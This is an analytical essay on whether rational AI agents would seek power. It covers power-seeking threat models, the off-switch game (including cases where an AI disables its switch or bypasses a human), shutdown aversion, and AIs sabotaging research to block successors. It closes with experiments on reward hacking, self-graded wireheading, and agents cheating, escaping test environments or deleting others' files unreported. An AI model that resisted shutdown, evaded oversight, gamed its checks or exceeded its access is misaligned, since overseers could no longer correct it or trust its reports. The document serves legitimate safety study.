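The threshold formula assumes an agent that makes plans, wants something and weighs its chances. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, started from the hypothesis that sufficiently strategic and intelligent planners have a reason, by default, to gain and keep power. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left this idea too vague, because having *some* reason to seek power is not the same as having enough reason overall. He lists three groups of conditions that an AI would have to meet before it made a dangerous bid:

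- *Agency*: the AI makes plans and acts on them, sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and includes seizing power among the options it considers.
- *Motivation*: it cares at least a little about what happens in the world as a result of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to benefit from hacking into more computers.
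- *Incentive*: its best plan for seizing power looks better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects ordinary AI development to produce systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or come close, because companies want AIs that can run a business or complete a week-long project. He thinks it much less clear that such systems will have the incentive. That depends on how satisfied an AI is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failing. He calls the dislike of the necessary steps *inhibition*. The cost *c* can represent it, which changes the formula to

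*p* > (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *c* − *f*),

as long as success is still worth more than failure.

Carlsmith illustrates the conditions with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, though she would have to live on the run. Suppose her present job is worth 0.4 to her, the money 1 and getting caught 0. If she has no scruples, she needs a chance of success above 40%, so she should go ahead. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of success by 0.3, she needs a chance above 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, so she should stay honest. If it lowers the value by 0.6 or more, she should refuse even if she is certain to succeed.

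Unlike contentment, an inhibition can stop an agent from taking power that would otherwise involve no sacrifice or risk. But an inhibition is part of what the agent values, so an agent would not acquire one just by planning better. An agent might also hold back because it was unsure what it ought to want.

Carlsmith believes that many writers skipped this analysis because they imagined an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure, and it could look for a route that avoided its inhibitions. If it would not lie, for instance, it might mislead people without saying anything false. Even a very slight preference for taking over, compared with its best alternative, would then be enough for it to try. Carlsmith thinks developers who had good control over an AI's inhibitions might still block most routes by making it unwilling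 to lie, manipulate, hack or take over at all.

He also doubts that the first superintelligent AI will necessarily be so dominant, because somewhat weaker AIs will already exist and people can use them to guard against it. But these weaker AIs might join forces with it or stop working for people at the same time.

### Whether power costs a ruler the truth

Even a successful bid for power may be worth less than it seems, because people tell powerful rulers what they want to hear. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler pretend to support him, so the more power he has over them, the harder it is for him to know who is loyal. Fear can distort other information too. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from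 villages that were starving.

If this applies to AI, power could cause delusion that the ruler did not choose and would not want. This delusion would also raise the chance of success needed to make seeking power rational. Suppose an agent values the status quo at 0.5 and expects to be so badly informed as a ruler that success would be worth only 0.6. It then needs a chance of success above 83%, compared with 50% if it would be well informed.

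Human dictators, however, seldom respond to the dilemma by giving up power. In Wintrobe's account, they keep it by buying loyalty and repressing opponents. An AI might also escape much of the dilemma. A dictator depends on officials to count the grain and on soldiers to keep him in office, and both groups can deceive him. An AI with its own sensors and machines could count the grain itself, and it would have little need to know what people thought of it if they could not remove it. The dilemma would remain if the AI had to work through other AIs with goals of their own.

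An AI that did need honest reports would have a reason to tolerate critics and protect the people who provided those reports, but not to share power with them. It might, for example, let newspapers print anything they liked while keeping control of every weapon and power station.

### Whether an AI would want a more capable successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI may choose not to become more intelligent, even though Bostrom lists greater intelligence as a convergent goal. A more capable AI with different goals would threaten the AI that created it, just as it would threaten people.

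Suppose an AI that makes paperclips considers building a better AI to make them. It could give the new AI the same objective its own designers gave it. If that objective rewards each machine only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two machines will compete for steel, and the better one will win. Rewarding both machines for the same paperclips would remove that conflict, but the first AI may not care about the objective. Its training might have taught it to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, because that was how it always earned its reward. If the new AI discovers that casting paperclips is faster, it may come to value casting instead. The designers might be delighted with the change, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted.

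The first AI also can't copy the goal it has actually learned, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that the AI can't interpret any better than people can. Making exact copies of itself may not help either, if each copy wants to be the one in control. Faster hardware is less risky, but getting it might mean building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Salib identifies three abilities that matter: recognising the danger, improving an AI, and *aligning* the improved AI, which means giving it the goals its creator wants. He thinks an AI is most likely to gain them in that order, because each ability seems to require most of what the previous one requires. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would choose to pause self-improvement until they had solved the alignment problem.

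The argument naturally extends Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would change what he wants. It gives an AI a good reason to be careful about its successors, but it would restrain the AI only partly and temporarily. An AI could pursue money, weapons and influence over officials without creating a successor, so this worry would not apply. Salib also accepts that the AI would stop holding back once it could align its successor. In the meantime, people might build superhuman AIs themselves.

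The threshold formula suggests another weakness. An AI should build a successor whose goals are uncertain if the chance that they match its own is high enough compared with what it stands to lose. Suppose an AI's developers will soon replace it, so the status quo is worth only 0.01 to it, and a successor with the wrong goals would be worth 0. A 2% chance of a successor with the right goals would then be enough. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive, so many AIs could be in this position.

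Fear of successors could also give AIs a motive to seek power. Salib suggests that AIs might work together to stop people from building more capable systems, by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a possible benefit, since it might protect people from a dangerous superintelligence. But AIs that did this would be taking an important decision away from people, even though they had held back from improving themselves.

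### Why bargaining is better than fighting

The most general argument for restraint comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that fighting destroys things both sides want. Both would be better off if they could agree in advance on roughly the division that war would produce.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a simple model of war in which each side has some chance of winning everything, but fighting destroys a fraction of what they are fighting over. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of defeating humanity and the fight would destroy a fifth of the world's resources. By fighting, the AI can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original total, and humanity can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. These shares add up to only 0.8, so both sides would do better with any agreement that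 gives the AI between 0.56 and 0.76 of the total and humanity the rest.

Supporters of legal rights for AIs have used this reasoning to argue that even an AI with strange goals could live peacefully among people. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability would probably be caught and switched off if it turned to theft or fraud, and then it could make no more paperclips. If the law allowed it to own property and sign contracts, it could open a paperclip factory instead. Supporters add that as people became less powerful, an AI would have less reason to attack them, because they would be less of an obstacle.

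One problem is that a bargain reflects what each side could win by fighting. If the AI's chance of victory rises to 99%, people can expect only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 from a fight, so they should accept any deal that leaves them with more than 0.8% of the total. There would be no war, but the AI would have almost everything. Fearon's argument explains why rational agents would avoid a costly fight, but not why they would limit what they take. It may not apply if the AI can harm people secretly, because nobody would know there was a deal to offer. Even an AI that no longer sees people as an obstacle might want the land they live on.

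The comparison with human society also leaves out people's consciences. Laws against theft work partly because most police officers and judges would not steal even when they could. If agents without scruples did those jobs, someone would have to watch them, and someone else would have to watch whoever did that.

Fearon identified two main reasons why rational states can fail to reach a bargain, and both could apply to AI. One is that states have private knowledge of their own strength and determination, and reason to mislead their rivals about it. An AI might find it especially hard to prove its strength, because showing people how it could defeat them would help them prevent it. More information does not always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler in the 1930s as it became surer of what he wanted.

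Fearon's other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer some agreement to fighting, but at least one would later have reason to break it. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can create this problem. Suppose that an AI has a 20% chance of winning a fight today and will have a 90% chance in a year, and that fighting would again destroy a fifth of everything. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the total from then on. If they wait, the AI will be able to insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, leaving them with no more than 0.28. Both sides would prefer a permanent agreement that gave people 0.7 and the AI 0.3 to fighting now. But the AI could do much better by breaking it next year, so people have reason to fight now.

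The AI might instead be the side losing power. If it expects its developers to retrain it or replace it with a better-guarded system, its chance of success will never be higher than today, and waiting could leave it with nothing. It may then have reason to act at once, even with poor odds.

Powell also describes how war can happen without a shift in power, because keeping enough forces to deter an enemy forever can take more resources than trying to eliminate the enemy once. A patient AI that had to guard its computers against people for centuries might attack them for this reason, even if they were never likely to win.

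### Promises and shifting power

A binding promise from the AI would solve the commitment problem. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers an AI that people could still shut down, which offers them a large share of the universe if they let it become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break its word. They think humans evolved a sense of honour because we had to deal with the same people repeatedly, and that training is unlikely to produce the same feeling in a machine. Once the AI was superintelligent, nobody could punish it, so it would have no practical reason to give anything away.

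The AI could try to bind itself by rewriting its utility function to value human interests alongside paperclips. Like the captured machine in Häggström's example, it would be changing its goal for the sake of the paperclips. But people would have to check that the change was real and would last, and they can't read an AI's goals well enough to do that. The AI may not know what it will want later, either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a four-year-old who makes promises he won't feel bound to keep as an adult.

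AIs might have less trouble holding one another to agreements. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their source code differs. Superintelligent AIs that could understand each other's code might make reliable agreements in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such AIs to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. If they are right, a balance of power among AIs might keep the peace between the AIs without protecting people.

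Thornley and MacAskill propose payments that avoid part of this difficulty because they do not rely on an AI's promise about the distant future. People would pay the AI a small amount each day, so that it would find cooperation worthwhile that day. The AI would have to trust people to pay, and Forethought expects small sums and a long record of payment to make that easier. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals.

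This arrangement still depends on the balance of power. The AI cooperates only while it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it is 95% sure that people will pay and its chance of success rises from 50% to 99%, even a very large payment will not be enough, and it will stop cooperating even if its goals and rationality stay the same. Forethought acknowledges that the method would fail with an AI that was nearly certain to win. It proposes that, before then, people have less powerful AIs help with safety research and reveal any goals their developers did not intend.

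A critic could object that caution only delays rebellion until it is more likely to work, whereas an AI without diminishing returns might try too early, fail and alert everyone to the danger. *Risk-averse AIs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that such an early warning is itself dangerous. On its illustrative figures, a risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 1%, and an attempt would probably have to get quite far before it persuaded governments to act.

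## Objectives that make restraint the rational choice

Payments and threats leave an AI's goal as it is and change only what the AI can gain by pursuing it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for changing the goal instead. He thinks AI research was wrong to define success as getting better at whatever fixed objective people specify. People can't list everything they care about, so a machine that takes their list as complete will sacrifice whatever they left out. It also has a reason to stop them from correcting the list.

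Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what those are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine is still an expected utility maximiser, but unlike the paperclip maximiser, it treats its current idea of the goal as a guess.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a small model. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would achieve that.

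Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always approves good actions and stops bad ones, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better if she has a working off switch, because she will press it only when the action would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare the reasoning to Good's theorem about free information.

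Now suppose the human judges wrongly at a rate of *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. If the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, the condition becomes *e* < 1 − *p*. In other words, the robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure will ignore anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. A robot that is certain gains nothing from deferring even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result in its own version of the game: if the robot has no uncertainty and the human sometimes errs, deferring is never the best choice.

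A robot should sometimes refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot itself decides whose judgement is too poor to trust, and a far more capable machine might distrust adults' judgement too.

Making a robot as unsure as possible is a poor way to get it to defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less confident than its evidence warrants defers more but does less good for its user. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

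The robot's restraint comes entirely from its objective and its uncertainty about that objective. If the robot were just as rational but valued carrying out the action at 10, whatever the human thought of it, acting would be worth 10 and deferring only 6, because the human would approve 60% of the time. The robot would therefore disable the switch.

### Unreliable answers and private information

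*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) begins its objections with Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice would turn down a booking with negative value, so Rob asks. But Neth points out that Rob might mishear the answer. If Rob mistook yes for no, or no for yes, 2% of the time, asking would be worth about 39.7, and Rob would book without asking.

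Neth also doubts that an advanced AI would always value Alice's answer. Good's theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update correctly, but exact updating takes too much computation for real machines, and a sophisticated agent would know that it could update incorrectly. The theorem also fails for some agents especially wary of risk, and people might want AIs to have that kind of caution. Asking could also change what Alice wants. A robot whose goal is to satisfy her preferences might have a reason to make them easier to satisfy, and an off switch would not prevent that.

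These objections show that deference is not guaranteed, though a robot that stops deferring for these reasons is still trying to help. The same is true in Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, who gave the human and the AI different information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code for deleting the files suits the old version or the new one, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

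| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The AI should therefore sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human.

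Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, telling the human more or letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the best AI defer less. In all these cases the human benefits when the AI bypasses her, but she can't easily distinguish this AI from one that bypasses her for its own ends, because both act on information she lacks.

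*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent that learns human values will shut down when it should. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed. Another is that the human never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed. Few real workplaces would meet either condition all the time.

### When the AI has the wrong list of possible goals

An AI can be unsure what people want and still be wrong about what they *might* want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models this possibility with a game in which an AI chooses between a modest action, always worth 1, and a bold one, worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the rest. Only the human knows which case applies. One AI in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the bold action at 54 where the true value is −50.

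The faulty AI expects at least 2 from the bold action in either case, so it takes that action whatever the human advises. This does harm in 5% of cases, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The other cases raise it by at most 1.45, so people would be better off without the AI. An off switch doesn't help if the AI can decide whether to obey it. The faulty AI's model of human values implies that switching it off could never be right, so it dismisses the order as a human error.

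Carey then makes the AI obey the switch automatically. People can now order the modest action and switch the AI off if it does something else. This policy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the AI can find a way to avoid the switch, the faulty version will use it. Designers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then even a sound AI would shut down when told to do something useful. Or they could offer a reward exactly equal to what the AI expects from continuing, so that it has no preference. Even the smallest side benefit would then determine its choice, so an AI that could reuse the switch's parts would take the switch apart.

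Carey concludes that an off switch is a last resort, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in an AI that has no incentive to remove it.

Even a well-built AI may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Suppose a very capable AI is unsure which of three goals people have. If it knew, it could achieve a result worth 10 to them, while people working without it would achieve 4. Letting people switch it off for good is therefore worth 4. If it instead avoids the switch, watches people until it knows their goal and then acts, the result is worth nearly 10. The AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to study people but not to obey them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, but they noted that a robot with other sources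 might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that if one of the three goals is what people really want, the AI is right to carry on, because they will get 10 instead of 4. This is a good answer, but it works only if the true goal is on the list. If it isn't, the AI will grow more and more confident of a false one and become another version of Carey's faulty machine. People would need the off switch most in that situation, and the AI's uncertainty would no longer protect the switch.

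*The Oversight Game* (2025) relies on training to make an AI ask for oversight, instead of on uncertainty about human preferences. The AI repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking, and the original off-switch game is a special case of this setup. The AI asks because of the rewards it learned from, so learning more about human preferences need not remove its motive. But it will keep asking only where its rewards favour asking.

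### A goal that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a reward-seeker that looks far ahead has a reason to take control of its reward. Two years earlier, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) had designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a reward-seeker for which power over the outside world would be useless.

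BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. If it persuaded the operator to leave and put it in charge of every power station on Earth, the episode's rewards would be final before the operator reached the first one, so controlling the power stations would earn BoMAI no reward.

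The room's walls and the goal's short time horizon restrain the planner here. If the same planner in the same room cared about its reward in all future episodes, it would have a strong reason to recruit the operator.

The argument also requires BoMAI to *believe* that the outside world can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues worry that it might settle on a proximal model, in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It might then trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the memory.

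To prevent this, they penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward needs memory to track the outside world while the episode runs, whereas one in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens needs memory only for the room. BoMAI multiplies a theory's initial probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory it needs. If β is 1/2 and the first theory needs ten more units than the second, it starts out 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times less probable, other things being equal. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless theories approaches 1.

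The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. The paper's evidence for this is only suggestive: among successful game-playing programs, those for larger environments used more memory. The result also concerns BoMAI's eventual behaviour, and the paper gives only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. Nobody could run BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.

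BoMAI separates the two theses because it has no incentive to seek power outside the room but still has one to obtain a false signal inside it. Its goal is high reward, whether or not it has done the work. Cohen and colleagues accept that it has an incentive to give the operator convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator raised its reward, but they doubt that the threat would be credible, since BoMAI can affect the world only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

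### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The nonprofit LawZero hopes to build a system with no goal of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three ingredients: what a system can do, how far it is directed at goals, and how intelligent it is. It proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third. This assumes that intelligence will not supply restraint, so something else about the design must supply it.

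*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of evidence. Before training, another process labels most human writing as claims that somebody made. If a man writes that he would do anything to stay in power, the system learns that he wrote it and tries to explain why, instead of learning to talk like him. The paper argues that the system can therefore predict how schemers will act without picking up their aims.

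The main restraint is a training rule that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence-invariance*. Trainers may never reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happened after somebody used its predictions. This matters because some forecasts change the outcome they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the predictor publishes a forecast of 5%, but a forecast of 99% would start a panic and make failure 99% likely. Both forecasts would be accurate. A common score for forecasts is the squared error, which would average 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. A system trained to minimise that error after publication would learn to publish the 99% forecast and cause the panic.

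LawZero's predictor can predict that a forecast would cause a panic, but its training never rewards it for causing one. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, separate code selects one using rules that people can inspect. The predictor also estimates the risk that releasing an answer would cause harm, and the same code withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require the predictor to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and prove that

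chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

When possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. C is how many times training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument depends on whether R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a random system would hardly ever make the right pattern of errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training directly selects for that pattern. The second claim is more doubtful. If the best predictors contained planners with aims of their own, training could favour them for their accuracy and so produce systems with those aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would have to either reveal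 itself in the explanations the system writes or keep up a pattern of errors that reduces its accuracy. They concede that some of the system's knowledge might never be expressed in words.

The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of predictors that interact, or agents that people build around the predictor. If someone asked the predictor which of a thousand plans would gain the most power, and then carried out that plan, they would have built a power-seeking agent from a component that has no goals. The labelling process is also only a list of requirements so far, and has yet to be turned into a working program.

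### An aversion to taking power

Designers could also try to give an agent one of Carlsmith's inhibitions, a dislike of seizing power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or press it itself. According to the theorem, the agent will try to prevent the shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on. This result assumes that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button, an assumption that an aversion to interfering would break.

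An aversion of fixed size to interfering with its shutdown button stops an agent from interfering only if the stakes are low enough. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of shutdown is 50%, so its expected utility is 7. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10%, and its expected utility is 9.4. An aversion that takes 3 off the value of interfering reduces this to 6.4, so the agent leaves the button alone. But if staying on were worth 100 and shutdown 40, interfering would be worth 94 − 3 = 91, compared with 70 for leaving the button alone, so the agent would interfere.

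The aversion could instead outrank everything else, so that no gain could compensate for interfering. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that reliable deference needs utilities ranked this strictly. It also calls for the agent to be uncertain about human preferences and to have incomplete preferences of its own, so that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor values them equally. But nearly everything an agent does slightly changes its chance of gaining power, so an agent that put avoiding power above all else might never get any work done.

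It also matters whose power-seeking the agent is averse to. An agent averse only to its own power-seeking will stay out of other people's struggles, but one that wants as little power-seeking in the world as possible has a reason to take control and stop everyone else.

Tarsney allows that an agent could dislike power-seeking enough to reject even the most useful kinds of power, so we can't say that any form of power attracts every agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider attraction to power as likely as aversion to it, and that agents with random goals might therefore still choose power more often than not. If so, the aversion has to come from designers or training, and a system that has it is not restrained by default in Omohundro's sense.

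Rationality helps an agent preserve such an aversion, as it does any other goal, even if the aversion is to the wrong thing. If training had taught the agent to dislike *being caught* taking power, better planning would only make the agent harder to catch.

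## What experiments on language models show

Experiments can test whether training has made today's systems averse to seizing power or only to being caught. Most of the relevant experiments use *language models*, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Companies turn these models into agents by giving them tools and tasks.

### Whether language models have stable goals

Arguments about rational agents apply to a language model only to the extent that it has goals and pursues them consistently. An expected utility maximiser with a fixed objective would make the same choice regardless of how the options were worded, and would copy a colleague only when copying served its goal.

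Language models are easier to sway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Each agent could do its task honestly or cheat to get past an automatic check. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

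Imitation explains the agents' cheating better than a fixed goal does. An agent that wants its work accepted may have good reason to copy a teammate's successful cheat, because the success shows that the cheat works. It has little reason to copy a cheat labelled as rejected, yet most agents did. On a different problem, with no teammates' submissions to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

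Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that the goals in GPT-5's standing instructions significantly affected its deceptive behaviour. A goal that comes from instructions can still guide a model during a task. A model told to keep a website running, for example, may plan for that as carefully as an agent that has never had another goal. But Carlsmith's conditions for a dangerous bid for power include caring about the results for long enough to gain power and then use it, and a model that takes up a new goal with every prompt is further from meeting them. When such a model misbehaves, the cause may be a goal, imitation or a misunderstanding, and researchers can't identify which by counting bad actions.

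### Letting a model set its own reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small models something close to a delusion box, namely control over the number that served as their reward. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds under each of three conditions:

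- *Control*: the model answers, and an outside score sets its reward.
- *Honest*: the model also grades its own answer between 0 and 1, but the outside score still sets its reward.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade is its reward.

A short proof in the paper shows that if honest work earns at most 0.2 on average, an ideal reward maximiser in the Selfgrade condition would always claim a perfect 1, however much or little weight it gives future rewards. Claiming a 1 earns at least 0.8 more on average than honest work in the current round and loses nothing later, because the same claim will be available next time.

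The trained models came close to this. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not.

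The Honest condition was necessary because these models overrate their summaries, by 0.55, even when the grade doesn't affect their reward. Inflated grades alone would therefore not be evidence of wireheading. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same grading prompt and differed only in whether the grade affected the reward, so the extra 0.37 in the Selfgrade condition comes from that link. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation reached only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and was near zero or negative in the Honest one.

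Some of the 0.55 may reflect differences in wording rather than overconfidence. The outside score compares a summary with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low mark. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two conditions, which used the same score.

It is harder to tell whether either model wanted the reward. Africa and Ting used a simple policy-gradient method, the only kind of training for which Turner had claimed that reward need not become a system's goal. Such training can make a model habitually give high grades within a few hundred rounds, even if the model never represents the fact that the grade it gives is its reward. The experiment shows that training can produce a false signal, but not that a planner chose one.

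Mistral's arithmetic supports this reading. In the Selfgrade condition, its accuracy stayed at about 0.75 while it inflated its grades. Mistral could probably do single-digit sums before training, and nothing in the training discouraged correct answers. Correct answers also earned no reward in that condition, so the result doesn't support Africa and Ting's suggestion that a capable enough model may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward.

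Larger models sometimes reason about what a test rewards. OpenAI found that by the end of training focused on capabilities, a model reasoned about this so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a safety test. A model can also recognise a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Together with the tests in which Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, such reasoning is better evidence that a model seeks reward than inflated grades are. But a model can think about a reward without valuing it.

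### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Models in everyday use don't normally set their own reward, but they can often pass a check without doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, these cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Further figures come from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

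| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates combine behaviour relevant to self-delusion with behaviour relevant to unchecked power-seeking, so readers can't tell from a single percentage how much of each a model showed. An agent that tampers with its scorer produces a false signal. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. That agent did free up the space, but it disregarded the people who lost the file, and such disregard is part of what makes power-seeking unchecked.

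The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within set rules. A set-up mistake made one of these tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which triggered a security alert. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test.

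Both incidents connect the two halves of the debate, because the agents sought access they should not have had in order to get a score they had not earned. The connection is weaker than the one Ring and Orseau described, in which an agent seeks safety to protect a false signal it already has. Here the agents sought access to complete one task, and an agent could do that without caring what happened to its score afterwards.

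### Reasoning towards a convenient answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for rationalisation in three small language models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints cited an expert. Others presented the answer as one the model had already given, and these changed the most answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin call a model's reasoning *motivated* if the model chooses the suggested answer with the hint but a different one without it. The models often argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

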